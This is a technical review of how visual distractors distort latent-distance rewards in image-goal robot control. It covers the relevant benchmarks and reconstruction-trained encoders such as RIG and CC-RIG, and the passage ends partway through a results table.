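# Visual distractors and latent-distance rewards: why image-goal distances react to irrelevant change, and which encoders resist it

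## How a goal image becomes a reward, and how irrelevant change enters it

In goal-conditioned visual control, a branch of machine learning, an agent receives an image of the desired outcome, such as a puck at the far side of a table. The agent, usually a robot arm or a simulated body, acts until its own camera shows the same outcome. The designer does not have to write a scoring rule for every task or install instruments to track every object, but the agent still needs a measure of how close it is to the goal.

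Many systems take that measure from an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a latent. The agent encodes the current camera image and the goal image, then computes the distance between the two latents. The latent-distance reward is the negative of that distance, so it rises towards zero as the latents get closer.

A camera also records distractors, which are things that vary but have no bearing on the task, such as the colour of the wall or a person walking past. If the encoder encodes a distractor in the latent, the distance depends on it. The agent may then lose reward when a passing cloud changes the light, or receive reward in the wrong place.

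### From pixel distance to latent distance

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, set out the reward in a form that later systems largely keep. With s for the current image, g for the goal image and e for the encoder, it reads:

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two lists' corresponding entries. In RIG, the encoder was half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

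Nair and colleagues rejected comparing the images pixel by pixel because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. Once a small puck on a plain table has moved by its own width, its old and new outlines no longer overlap, so moving it ten times as far gives the same pixel distance. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) adds, citing earlier robotics work, that large objects dominate a pixel comparison, so the position of the robot's arm can outweigh the position of the object it should move.

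The RIG experiments support using plain latent distance as the reward. On a simulated pushing task, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and found that the agent learned faster from latent distance than from pixel error. They also tried a weighted latent distance with a neater probabilistic interpretation, but it did clearly worse, and they suspected that the weights sometimes produced enormous rewards. On a real arm, RIG left the puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that worked directly on pixels. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the pixel method's controller also took raw images as input. None of these experiments deliberately varied the background.

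The advantage of latents is less certain when the background does vary. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) randomly altered the backgrounds of two simulated tasks and counted how often the system had to replan before it succeeded. Pixel distance did worse than distance between the features of DINO, a large pretrained vision model, on a box-opening task, but better on a brick-sliding task. The paper also proposes masking out the background with a segmentation tool before measuring either distance, which is practical if someone can specify which regions matter.

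### Two uses of the distance

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. RIG learns a value function Q(z, a, z_g), which estimates the total future reward after the agent takes action a at latent z with goal latent z_g. For each recorded step, the learner adjusts Q to shrink the gap between that estimate and r + γ max Q(z′, a′, z_g). Here r is the step's reward, z′ is the next latent, the maximum runs over next actions a′, and γ is a factor below one that discounts later rewards. Because the reward depends only on two latents, RIG can recompute it for an old step with a new goal.

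A distractor in the latent affects the reward on every recorded step, and it also affects the controller, which reads the same latents. It can also affect how experimenters judge progress. On the real pushing task, Nair and colleagues had no sensor for the puck during training, so their learning curve plots the latent-distance reward. They measured the final distances in centimetres separately, by hand.

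The other use is planning. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action, and a latent planner searches for actions whose predicted latent ends close to the goal latent. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a compact version. Their planner starts from the encoded current image, applies the world model H times to obtain a predicted final latent ẑ_H, and assigns the action sequence the cost

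C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

To find a cheap sequence it uses the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidate action sequences at random from a probability distribution.
2. Predict where each one leads and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest candidates and refit the distribution to them.
4. Draw a new batch from the refitted distribution, and repeat.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) draws 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds, so it ranks 9,000 plans by latent distance before the agent moves. The agent then executes only the first few actions of the best-ranked plan, takes a new image and plans again, which is called model-predictive control. Frequent replanning limits the effect of prediction errors, which accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. It does not correct errors in the distance, because every new plan's distance comes from the same encoder.

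In *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for such experiments, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) treat reinforcement learning and planning as two ways to solve the same control problem. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy over many trajectories, while planning optimises actions at test time. They also count at least five recent projects that each wrote their own version of the cross-entropy method, with subtle differences that make published success rates hard to compare. Cost functions also differ. LeWorldModel uses the squared distance at the final latent only, while Byrd and colleagues sum unsquared distances over every predicted step.

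Latent distance can mislead a planner even without distractors. You et al. placed a simulated agent at each position in a two-room world and encoded the view. Within 12 pixels of one goal, measured along the shortest path, the distance ranked positions well, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Over the whole space, the correlation was −0.17. A similar test in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) found that, away from the goal, the cost can favour a similar-looking position on the wrong side of a wall. Both tests used rendered views instead of predictions, so the errors came from the distance itself. An experiment on distractors therefore needs a distractor-free run of the same system for comparison. Otherwise, researchers will blame the background for failures that also occur without distractors.

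### What actions influence and what changes by itself

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) formally defined irrelevant change in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. In their example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. Its actions affect its position but not the ducks, the ripples or the sunlight. These change with some continuity from one moment to the next, so the agent cannot treat them as independent noise in each frame.

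Their model, the exogenous block MDP, extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem by states, actions and transition probabilities. It splits the state of the world into a part k that actions can influence and an exogenous part ξ that they cannot. (Efroni and colleagues write s for k, but s already stands for the current image here.) Both the starting state and the transitions factor:

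μ(k, ξ) = μ(k) · μ_ξ(ξ)

T(k′, ξ′ | k, ξ, a) = T(k′ | k, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ)

Here μ gives the probabilities of starting states and T those of next states. The action a appears only in the factor for k, and neither part affects the other. The world renders one image from both parts. The word "block" refers to a further assumption that two different states never produce the same image. Some function therefore recovers k from a single image and discards ξ, so an ideal encoder exists. But another function recovers ξ just as well, and the definition doesn't specify which of the two an encoder should learn.

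Byrd and colleagues apply this model to visual distractors, but they exclude objects that hide the task and scenes in which the two parts interact, such as a person working next to the robot. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) uses a looser split, in which the exogenous part may influence the controllable part but not the reverse. Its example is a mobile phone network, where the number of customers affects performance whatever the operator does.

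"Controllable" also does not mean "relevant". A cup that the arm could knock over belongs to k, but it is still a distractor if the task doesn't require the arm to touch it. A conveyor belt may be outside the agent's control and still be relevant because its motion determines when the agent should grasp.

### Four cases of visual change

Experiments on distractors differ in what changes and when. An episode, in what follows, is one attempt at the task from start to reset.

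- A fixed distractor stays the same within an episode and changes between episodes, like the wall colour of whichever room the robot is in. In the equations, ξ′ = ξ.
- A moving distractor changes during an episode. Byrd and colleagues slide coloured rectangles along the edges of the image at 3 to 18 pixels per step, placed so that they never cover the task.
- An unseen distractor appears at test time and was absent from training. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, recolour the background only at test time, a change that cost the planner DINO-WM up to 40% of its success rate in a maze.
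- The goal image may come from a different setting than the current view. Someone photographs the tidy table in the morning, and the robot works under lamps in the evening.

A distractor can be both moving and unseen in training, like the coloured dots that Toso and colleagues also add at test time, which drift through the maze. The rectangles used by Byrd and colleagues move too, but they appeared in the training images. Success against one kind of distractor is therefore weak evidence of success against another.

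The mismatched goal image is a separate case because the reward subtracts one latent from another. If an encoder records the wall colour in separate entries of the latent, and the same wall appears in both images, those entries cancel. A fixed distractor, even a garish one, can then be harmless to the distance unless the goal photograph was taken elsewhere.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the encoder records the task and the background in separate entries of the latent. Let c be the gap between the current image and the goal image in the task entries, and n the gap in the background entries. The distance is √(c² + n²). If both images come from the same room in the same light, n is 0. If the goal photograph comes from another room, n might be 4.

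| Task offset c | Distance if n = 0 | Distance if n = 4 | Distance if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.12 | 5.10 |
| 0 (at the goal) | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Without the background gap, every step towards the goal raises the reward by 1. With n = 4, the first step raises it by 0.53, the next by 0.35 and the last by only 0.12. The slope of the distance with respect to c is c/√(c² + n²), which falls to zero at the goal whenever n is not zero. The agent therefore gets the weakest guidance near the goal, where a task such as inserting a plug requires the most precision.

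Irrelevant change does more harm when the reward is a success test. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) gives a reward of 1 when the latent distance falls below a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. It derives ε from the distances between moments a few steps apart within successful demonstrations. Its robots used encoded state measurements rather than camera images, but an image-based system could use the same rule. A threshold derived from demonstrations in one room would reflect ordinary movement but not a change of room. In the example, an agent exactly at the goal has a latent distance of 4, so with a threshold of 1 it never receives the reward.

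If the background changes during the episode so that n rises from 4 to 5, the measured distance at the goal is 5, the same as it was at c = 3 before the change. The reward is therefore also the same, and doesn't reflect the agent's progress.

### When the agent's choices change

For any constant n, a smaller c always means a smaller distance, so the rows in the table stay in the same order. A constant offset in separate entries therefore doesn't change the ranking of states. A planner that compares only final states, as LeWorldModel does, chooses the same plan as it would without the offset if its predictions are accurate.

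However, when the backgrounds differ, a much smaller prediction error can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose a plan reaches the goal, but the world model gets the background slightly wrong and predicts n = 4.13 instead of 4. The plan's distance is then 4.13, which is larger than the 4.12 of a plan that stops at c = 1. If the backgrounds matched, the error would have to exceed 1 to reverse the ranking.

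A constant offset doesn't change how single states rank, but it can change which route has the lower total distance. Suppose two routes are each scored at two moments. The first is at c = 3 and then reaches the goal, while the second stays at c = 2. With n = 0 the distances add up to 3 and 4, so the first route scores better. With n = 4 they add up to 9 and 8.94, so the second does. Over a longer horizon the first route scores better again, but planners often look only a few steps ahead. Byrd and colleagues, for example, plan five actions at a time.

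Squaring the distance removes this effect, because c² and n² are separate terms in the sum c² + n². The squared totals are 9 against 8 without the offset and 41 against 40 with it. The squared distance favours hovering in both cases because it penalises large gaps heavily, and the offset adds the same 32 to each total. Dietterich and colleagues proved more generally that if the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that depends on the agent, any policy that is optimal for the agent's part is optimal for the whole. Their theorem holds even when the exogenous part changes over time, as long as actions do not influence it. It applies to the squared distance when the encoder keeps the background separate, but not in general to the plain distance in RIG's reward.

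Even then, the moving background slows learning. As n drifts between 4 and 5, the squared-distance reward swings by 9, while the last step to the goal changes it by only 1. The learner needs many trials to average out the swings. Dietterich and colleagues derived a bound on the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value. When the exogenous reward is uncorrelated with the agent's own, any variance in it raises that bound.

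The planner can rank final states in the wrong order when the background gap differs between candidate plans. The gap should be the same for every plan, because all candidates start from the same image and a truly exogenous background evolves in the same way whatever the agent does. But a world model that feeds the whole latent and the action into one predictor isn't guaranteed to predict the same background for every plan. Suppose it predicts n = 5 for the plan that reaches the goal and n = 4 for a plan that stops at c = 2. The costs, before squaring, are 5 and 4.47, so the planner chooses the plan that stops short. Actions can also actually change the visible background, for instance when the camera is on the robot's wrist or when the arm covers a bright patch of wall.

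The remaining failure can occur even when the background is still. Suppose the encoder mixes background and task information, so that one entry of the latent is p + b, where p is the puck's position and b depends on the room's brightness. The goal is at p = 0, and b is 0 in the goal photograph but 2 in the current, brighter room. The distance is then |p + 2|, which is 2 when the puck is at the goal and 0 when it is two units past it, at p = −2. The agent therefore pushes the puck to the wrong place, and the success test passes. A better planner would reach the same wrong place more reliably.

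An encoder free of all these faults would satisfy a condition that Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call perfect alignment in *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs*. They consider several environments that share the same states and goals but have different backgrounds, and they hold some back for testing. A perfectly aligned encoder gives two images the same latent if and only if they show the same underlying state. The "if" makes n zero whatever the background does. The "only if" rules out collapse, in which an encoder gives nearly the same latent to different states and so makes both n and c zero. Training can enforce the condition only across the environments it includes. For an unseen background, Han and colleagues bound the performance loss, but the bound contains a term for the new environment that they could not calculate without further assumptions.

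## What the distracting-control benchmarks measure

Most experiments on visual distractors use benchmarks without goal images. In these benchmarks, a simulated body learns to walk, reach or balance a pole from camera images while the designers vary the background, colours or viewpoint. The encoder faces the same kinds of irrelevant change as in a goal-image system, but the reward comes from the simulator rather than from a latent distance, so the scores are only limited evidence about latent distances.

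### The Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a widely used set of simulated control tasks. Its lighting and background never change, so every change in the image is relevant to the task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added distractors to six of these tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and walking.

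The Distracting Control Suite fills the background with scenes from DAVIS 2017, a collection of real videos. It also shifts the colours of all the bodies at random, moves the camera around the body and towards or away from it, and tilts the camera sideways. The background, colours and camera can each be static or dynamic. In the dynamic setting, the video plays forwards and then backwards so that it never jumps, and the colours and camera drift in small random steps.

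For camera and colour changes, a number from 0 to 1 sets the difficulty. At 1, the camera can swing by up to 90 degrees, and its distance from the body can range from 0.5 to 2.5 times the original. At 0.2, the limits are 18 degrees and 0.9 to 1.3 times the original distance. For colours, the number is the largest change in each of the red, green and blue channels. For backgrounds, the difficulty is usually the number of different videos, up to 60, but in one experiment it is the weight of the video in a blend with the original background.

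In that experiment, agents trained on clean images and saw distractors only at test time. The best methods, which all randomly cropped the training images, averaged between 801 and 836 out of 1,000 without distractors. They lost half their score at a camera setting of 0.2, a colour setting of 0.6, or a background weight below 0.1, where the original background still made up more than nine tenths of the blend. Whether the distractors moved made no apparent difference.

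Training with distractors helped against new backgrounds, helped somewhat against camera changes and hardly helped against colour changes. As Stone and colleagues added training videos, scores on the training videos fell, while scores on 30 unseen videos rose and then levelled off. More variety in the training images therefore helped only up to a point, at least with the small encoders of the time. Training on moving backgrounds worked better than training on still ones, possibly because the agent saw a new distraction in every frame instead of one per episode.

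Combined distractors lowered scores more than expected from their separate effects. QT-Opt with random cropping was one of the better methods. At the "easy" level (camera and colour at 0.1, four videos) with moving distractors, it kept 80% of its clean score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the background did. If these losses were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three together, but it kept 42%. At the "medium" level (camera and colour at 0.2, eight videos), it would have kept 39% if the losses were independent, but it kept 13%. Stone and colleagues also ran blind agents, whose camera pointed away from the task, and the other agents barely beat them at the medium level with moving distractors. An encoder that can handle a new background may still fail when the viewpoint changes too.

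### Three later or parallel benchmarks

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark on the same control suite. Agents train in one clean scene, so they have not seen any of the test distractors before. Two of the benchmark's four levels change the colours of the background, the floor and the body. The other two play videos. The easy video level replaces only the sky, and the hard one replaces the whole background, including the floor.

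Removing the floor also removes information the agent can use to judge its own position. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) tested a standard agent trained without augmentation. It averaged 642 in the clean scenes, 563 with the easy videos and 175 with the hard ones. The missing floor may partly explain the large drop at the hard level, which also draws on 100 videos instead of 10.

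DMC-VB, by Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), is a dataset of recorded behaviour from which agents learn without further trial and error. It covers three walking or running tasks and seven mazes that a four-legged "ant" must cross. The walking and running tasks come with no distractors, fixed distractors or moving distractors, which affect the background, the camera and the body's colour. The mazes vary the colours and textures of the walls and floor. Each image is paired with the simulator's true state, so experimenters can compare a policy trained on images with one trained on states. Ortiz and colleagues found a large performance gap between the two. They also pretrained encoders with several common objectives, froze them and trained a policy on top, but this never did better than learning the encoder and policy together by imitation.

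RL-ViGen, by Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), covers walking, table-top manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and dexterous hands. It varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout and the robot's body. None of the eight algorithms compared did best throughout, and all of them did poorly with new road layouts or a different robot arm. Those two changes can alter what the agent should do, so they are not distractors in the sense used here. The navigation task gives the agent an image of its destination, which makes it the closest of these tests to goal-image control. However, the success rates that Yuan and colleagues report for it do not show how the latent distance behaves.

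### Scores on held-out backgrounds in late 2026

Freed, Singh and colleagues published the most recent comparison on the Distracting Control Suite in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (November 2026). Their method, VIBES, aims for a bisimulation, which groups two situations together if every action yields the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. Two views that differ only in the wallpaper can therefore share a group.

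VIBES trains the latent to predict the reward and the next latent. A second network, the adversary, predicts the next latent from the full history of images and actions. If it does better than the world model, which predicts from latents, the encoder has discarded useful information, and training penalises the difference. This penalty only prevents the encoder from discarding too much. As Freed and colleagues point out, an encoder that kept everything would also satisfy the objective. To make the encoder drop the background, they add a fixed amount of noise to a latent of fixed length, which limits the information it can carry.

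The tests used the easy level, with all three kinds of distractor moving at once. Agents trained with four background videos and were tested with four different ones. The table gives some of the average scores after 500,000 steps.

| Method | Mean of six tasks | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt with random cropping | 343 | 428 | 109 |
| DreamerV3, a world model trained by reconstruction | 277 | 332 | 547 |
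| CoRe, trained with a contrastive objective | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| HRSSM, which combines masking with bisimulation | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| VIBES architecture, trained by reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |

The best mean is about twice the 343 that Stone and colleagues obtained with QT-Opt and random cropping, their best result at this level. It is still below the 836 that their strongest method reached on clean images, and it comes from the easier of the suite's two standard levels. Freed and colleagues took the QT-Opt and CoRe figures from earlier papers rather than rerunning those methods, so small differences mean little. CoRe does significantly better than VIBES on the walking task.

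The largest difference is on Reacher, where an arm must touch a target that appears in a new place each time. Freed and colleagues suggest that many encoders mainly represent what actions influence. Actions do not affect the target's position, so the latent may under-represent it, although the reward depends on it. In the previous section's formal model, the target is relevant even though it belongs to the exogenous part ξ. If an encoder left the target out, the latent distance could not reflect whether the arm had reached it.

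This explanation is a hypothesis, since Freed and colleagues did not measure how much information about the target each method's latent encodes. It also fits some methods better than others. QT-Opt with random cropping learns its encoder directly from the reward and scored 969 on Reacher without distractors, so it could evidently locate the target in that setting.

Progress also depends on the kind of change. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them on seven types of distraction under RL-ViGen's rules. Their method averaged 778 on the control suite, compared with 599 for TD-MPC2, the planning system it builds on. On table-top manipulation, their method averaged 132 and TD-MPC2 averaged 40. Camera rotations that the agent had not seen in training remained difficult.

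### A disturbed image with an undisturbed reward

In the simulated control tasks above, the distractors change the image but not the reward. Stone and colleagues alter the colours, camera and background just before the simulator draws the image, without changing the physics. In DMC-VB's mazes, the reward is the negative length of the shortest path from the ant to its target, scaled to lie between −1 and 0, so repainting the walls doesn't affect it.

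If the task depends only on k, the part of the world that actions can influence, the two kinds of reward are:

benchmark: r = R(k, a)

goal image: r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

In the distracting-control benchmarks, the background changes what the agent sees but not its reward, so over many trials the agent can learn which image features go with reward and disregard the rest. When the reward is instead a latent distance to a goal image, the background can change the reward too. If that distance is smallest when the puck is in the wrong place, the agent cannot detect the error from its reward.

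A policy can also ignore the background even if its encoder does not. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) make this point about value functions in *VIBR*, where they write the value as Q = φ · w, with φ the latent and w a vector of learned weights. If two views of the same state give the same φ, they give the same Q. The converse does not hold, because w can give zero weight to the entries of φ that encode the background.

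In the earlier worked example, the task gap is c and the background gap is n. A value function that gives these gaps weights of −1 and 0 outputs −c for any n. The latent distance has no learned weights and counts both gaps equally.

Dupuis and colleagues trained value estimates to be consistent across different views of the same state, without requiring the latents to match. On the Distracting Control Suite, their aggregate score was 65% higher than the best competing method's, while a simple method that forced the encoder's outputs to match failed. Their experiment shows that an agent can score well without any training objective that aligns the latents, but it didn't measure latent distances.

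Freed and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a second benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of one of 88 real indoor backgrounds. The background stays the same throughout an episode. For each frame, they found the five closest frames from other episodes by latent distance, after scaling each entry of the latent by its variance, and counted how many had the same background. An encoder that ignored the background would produce a match about 1.1% of the time. The share was 8.0% on the cube task and 5.6% on the tap task for VIBES, and about 41% on both for DreamerV3.

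Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 on the cube task and 851 on the tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, though the differences were not statistically significant. A policy can therefore succeed with an encoder that often places images from the same room close together, even when the arm and cube are in different positions. If the goal photograph came from another room, distances computed with such an encoder could be badly misleading. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters and twice as many simulator interactions, so the comparison doesn't show that its latent was equally efficient.

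An encoder can also discard information that a goal image needs. On Reacher, the nearest neighbours of a VIBES latent included views in which the arm and target had both rotated around the centre. These views are equivalent for touching the target, but if the goal photograph shows the arm at a particular angle, a small latent distance would not guarantee that angle. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES learns its latent for a single reward and must relearn it when the reward changes, but a goal-image agent is supposed to use one encoder for many goals.

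The tasks also make the results harder to apply to image-goal rewards. Half of the tasks in the Distracting Control Suite are running, walking and spinning, which reward continuing motion, and a single goal image can show posture but not speed.

### A robot with a camera-based reward

The real-robot experiment by Grooten and colleagues is an exception to the simulator's clean reward, and shows what happens when the reward does come from an image. They attached a camera to the tip of a UR5, an industrial robot arm, and placed a monitor in front of it. The robot had to bring the camera close to a red dot on the screen. At each step, a program marked every pixel that counted as red and computed

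r = (c / hw) · Σ M W

where h and w are the height and width of the image, M is 1 for a red pixel and 0 otherwise, and W falls from 1 at the centre of the image to near 0 at its edges. The scaling factor c was 800, and the program limited the result to between 0 and 4. The reward therefore rose as the dot filled more of the image and moved towards the middle.

The robot trained with a white background and was then tested with five videos playing behind the red dot. A red car driving across the middle of the screen could have raised the measured reward without the arm moving. To prevent this, Grooten and colleagues adjusted the colour thresholds for red pixels and chose videos with no strong red. They note that a test with other red objects in view would need a different way of computing the reward.

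With these precautions in place, their agent earned 0.74 per step during the last tenth of each episode with the videos, compared with 1.95 on the white background. An agent trained without augmentation earned 0.32 and 1.38. The videos contributed little to the reward, so the drop mostly reflects where the arm ended up. This makes the experiment a fair test of the policy, but not of whether an image-based reward can withstand a distracting background.

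Grooten and colleagues could protect their reward because they had written the rule and knew it depended on red. A designer who uses a latent distance doesn't know which colours or objects to keep out of the room. The robot also learned on the white background, so a corrupted reward would have spoiled only the measurement, whereas in a system that keeps learning in a busy room it would spoil the learning too.

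### What a score implies about the encoder

A high score is evidence about the encoder only if the policy uses the image. In RL-ViGen's driving test, the DrQ algorithm kept some of its performance in unseen weather. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it produced the same distribution of actions whatever the camera showed, in which case distractors would not affect it, however poor its encoder. Stone and colleagues' blind agents provide a useful check, because a score is weak evidence about the encoder if an agent that cannot see the task can match it.

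When a policy clearly beats that baseline, its latent must contain the information needed for the task in a form the policy can use. This is clearest when the encoder is frozen before the policy learns, as in the pretraining experiments of Ortiz and colleagues. If the score also holds up on new backgrounds, the features the policy relies on are reasonably stable. The score does not measure how much of the background the rest of the latent encodes, which matters because the latent distance is computed over the whole latent.

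Low scores are more informative about the distance. A policy can learn to give some entries of the latent more weight than others, and the benchmark's accurate reward helps it find the right weights. If it still can't separate the task from the background, a distance that weights every entry equally is unlikely to do better. A low score can also result from too little data or a hard control problem. The paired states in DMC-VB help rule out these causes. If a policy learns the task from states but not from images of the same episodes, the difficulty is in extracting the state from the images.

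### A direct test of the distance

To test the distance itself, an experimenter needs the true state for every image and control over the background. The test would have four parts:

1. Draw the same state in front of several backgrounds, and several states in front of the same background. The latent distances in the first set should be much smaller than those in the second. Both sets are necessary, because an encoder that has collapsed gives almost no distance in either.
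2. Choose a goal image and rank many states by latent distance and by true distance to the goal. Repeat the ranking with a goal image that has a different background. You and colleagues made this kind of comparison without distractors in their two-room world.
3. Find the state with the smallest latent distance and measure how far it is from the true goal. A ranking over a large area can look good even when the lowest point has moved by a few centimetres, which is enough to ruin a precise task.
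4. Let an agent learn or plan with the latent distance, but judge its success by the true state. Run the same system without distractors for comparison.

The tools for most of this already exist. The Distracting Control Suite can render one state in front of many backgrounds, and Freed and colleagues did so with ten Reacher trajectories and ten videos. When they plotted the resulting latents on a two-dimensional map, the points moved with the task and barely moved with the video. Such a map distorts distances, so the test would have to use the original latents. DMC-VB records the ant's position in its mazes, so an experimenter could compute the shortest path to any goal. It also includes versions without the visible target, which would otherwise differ between images. The last part of the test requires a goal-image agent, which a platform such as stable-worldmodel can supply.

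The experimenter should run all four parts separately with fixed, moving and unseen distractors, and with goal images from a different setting, where the background no longer cancels out.

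## Encoders trained by reconstruction

RIG, the goal-image system from the first section, trains its encoder by reconstruction, in which a second network, the decoder, learns to reproduce the image from the latent. This needs no rewards or labels, so the encoder can learn from whatever the camera records while a robot moves at random.

### The variational autoencoder objective

RIG uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each image s, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the latent. During training, the system draws a latent z at random from this distribution, q(z | s), and the decoder tries to redraw s from it. Training minimises

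L = −E[log p(s | z)] + β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term is large when the decoder gives the true image a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from a fixed standard normal distribution p(z). A latent that carried no information about the image could match p(z) exactly, making this term zero. The second term therefore penalizes information in the latent, and β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, Nair and colleagues use the mean of q as the latent. They found that distances in the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the second term, often did not lead to meaningful behaviour.

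The case for reconstruction rests on the first term. An encoder that only has to predict its own next latent can do well by encoding a repetitive background and dropping the agent, which is harder to predict. A reconstruction loss penalizes every pixel of a missing arm, however unpredictable the arm is. It also heavily penalizes collapse, because a decoder cannot reconstruct different images from the same latent. An encoder trained on reward alone can keep too little information. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated humanoid, whose centre of mass is enough to predict the reward for moving forward, although the agent may need the pose of the whole body to choose its actions.

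However, reconstruction also trains the encoder to record the wall. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *STARWM* that the training signal grows with the area something covers in the image, whatever its importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a puck covers 40 pixels and differs from the table by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 40 × 0.5² = 10 to the squared error. Missing a slight change of light, 0.1 over 2,000 pixels of wall, adds 2,000 × 0.1² = 20. An encoder with room for only one of the two gets a lower error by recording the light. Reconstruction therefore keeps the agent in the latent only if the agent is large in the image or the latent has capacity to spare.

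Fu and colleagues showed this competition for capacity with Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3. They trained it on a running task with world models at half, full and double the usual size. Against a plain background, model size hardly affected scores, so even the smallest model had enough capacity to represent the body. Against a complex background, scores were much lower and rose with model size.

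*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows more directly how reconstruction uses a model's capacity. It studies models that learn from video without action labels and infer a latent for the change between two frames. On scenes from the Distracting Control Suite, a model trained to reconstruct the whole next frame reproduced the background video, the camera shake and the random body colours almost pixel for pixel. When the loss covered only a mask around the agent, the model still reproduced the agent sharply, but everything outside the mask became a vague texture.

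Plain Euclidean distance counts all the background information in the latent. The VAE's second term pulls each latent entry towards a spread of about one across the dataset, so an entry that records the wall's colour will tend to vary about as much as one that records the puck's position. The weighted distance that RIG also tried would not obviously help, because its weights reflect how precisely the encoder estimates each entry, and a large wall is usually easier to encode precisely than a small puck.

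### A puck that changes colour

A year after introducing RIG, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019) tested it under visual variation in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*. They gave the puck in a simulated pushing task a random colour in each episode. RIG never improved on its initial random policy. Their new version, CC-RIG, approached the performance of an agent with access to the true state.

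CC-RIG conditions the VAE on the first frame of the episode, s₀:

1. A separate encoder turns s₀ into a context latent, z_c. A decoder must redraw s₀ from z_c alone, so z_c has to record the scene, including the puck's colour.
2. The main encoder receives the current image s_t together with z_c and outputs a second latent, z_t.
3. The main decoder redraws s_t from z_t and z_c together.
4. The information penalty applies to z_t but not to z_c.

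The training loss is then

L = −E[log p(s_t | z_t, z_c)] + β · KL(q(z_t | s_t, z_c) ‖ p(z)) − log p(s₀ | z_c)

The decoder already gets the colour from z_c, so recording it again in z_t would raise the penalty without improving the picture. The solution with the lowest loss therefore uses z_t only for what can change after the first frame, such as the puck's position.

The reward is the negative distance between the pairs (z_t, z_c) and (z_g, z_c), where z_g is the goal latent. Both pairs contain the same z_c, so the reward depends only on the distance between z_t and z_g. The policy still receives z_c. In a second test, a point robot of random colour had to get round walls in one of 15 layouts. The walls are constant within an episode and don't enter the distance, but they are highly relevant to the task, and the policy can use them through z_c. CC-RIG again approached the performance of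 the agent with true state, though it needed more samples, while RIG levelled off at a poor score.

The method therefore handles fixed distractors, but not ones that change during the episode. If a cloud darkens the table halfway through, the first frame doesn't contain the change, so z_t must record it for the decoder to redraw the image. The method separates what stays constant from what changes, so it separates background from task only while the background stays constant.

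A goal photograph from another room is also a problem for CC-RIG. The method encodes the goal with the current episode's first frame as context, but in training the two images always come from the same episode, so training doesn't determine whether z_g will omit an unfamiliar wall or encode it as a difference.

RIG's failure may come from its practice goals as well as its latent distance. During practice, RIG samples latent goals from p(z). If the puck is blue and the sampled latent represents a red one, no push can reach the goal. Nair and colleagues attribute much of the failure to such infeasible goals. CC-RIG samples a new z_g but keeps the current z_c, so its goals show the puck that is there. Because CC-RIG changes both the practice goals and the distance, comparing it with RIG cannot separate their effects. Running RIG with its original distance but with goals taken from the same episode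 would help separate them.

On a real robot arm the gain was smaller. The training data came from about three hours of interaction with 20 objects, placed one at a time in a bin. The team also altered the colours of the training images to cope with changes in brightness over the day.

| | Median distance from goal | Mean pixel gap | Mean VAE distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIG | 17.1 cm | 93.9 | 2.41 |
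| CC-RIG | 14.0 cm | 56.8 | 2.17 |
| CC-RIG, new objects | 11.5 cm | 53.1 | 1.91 |

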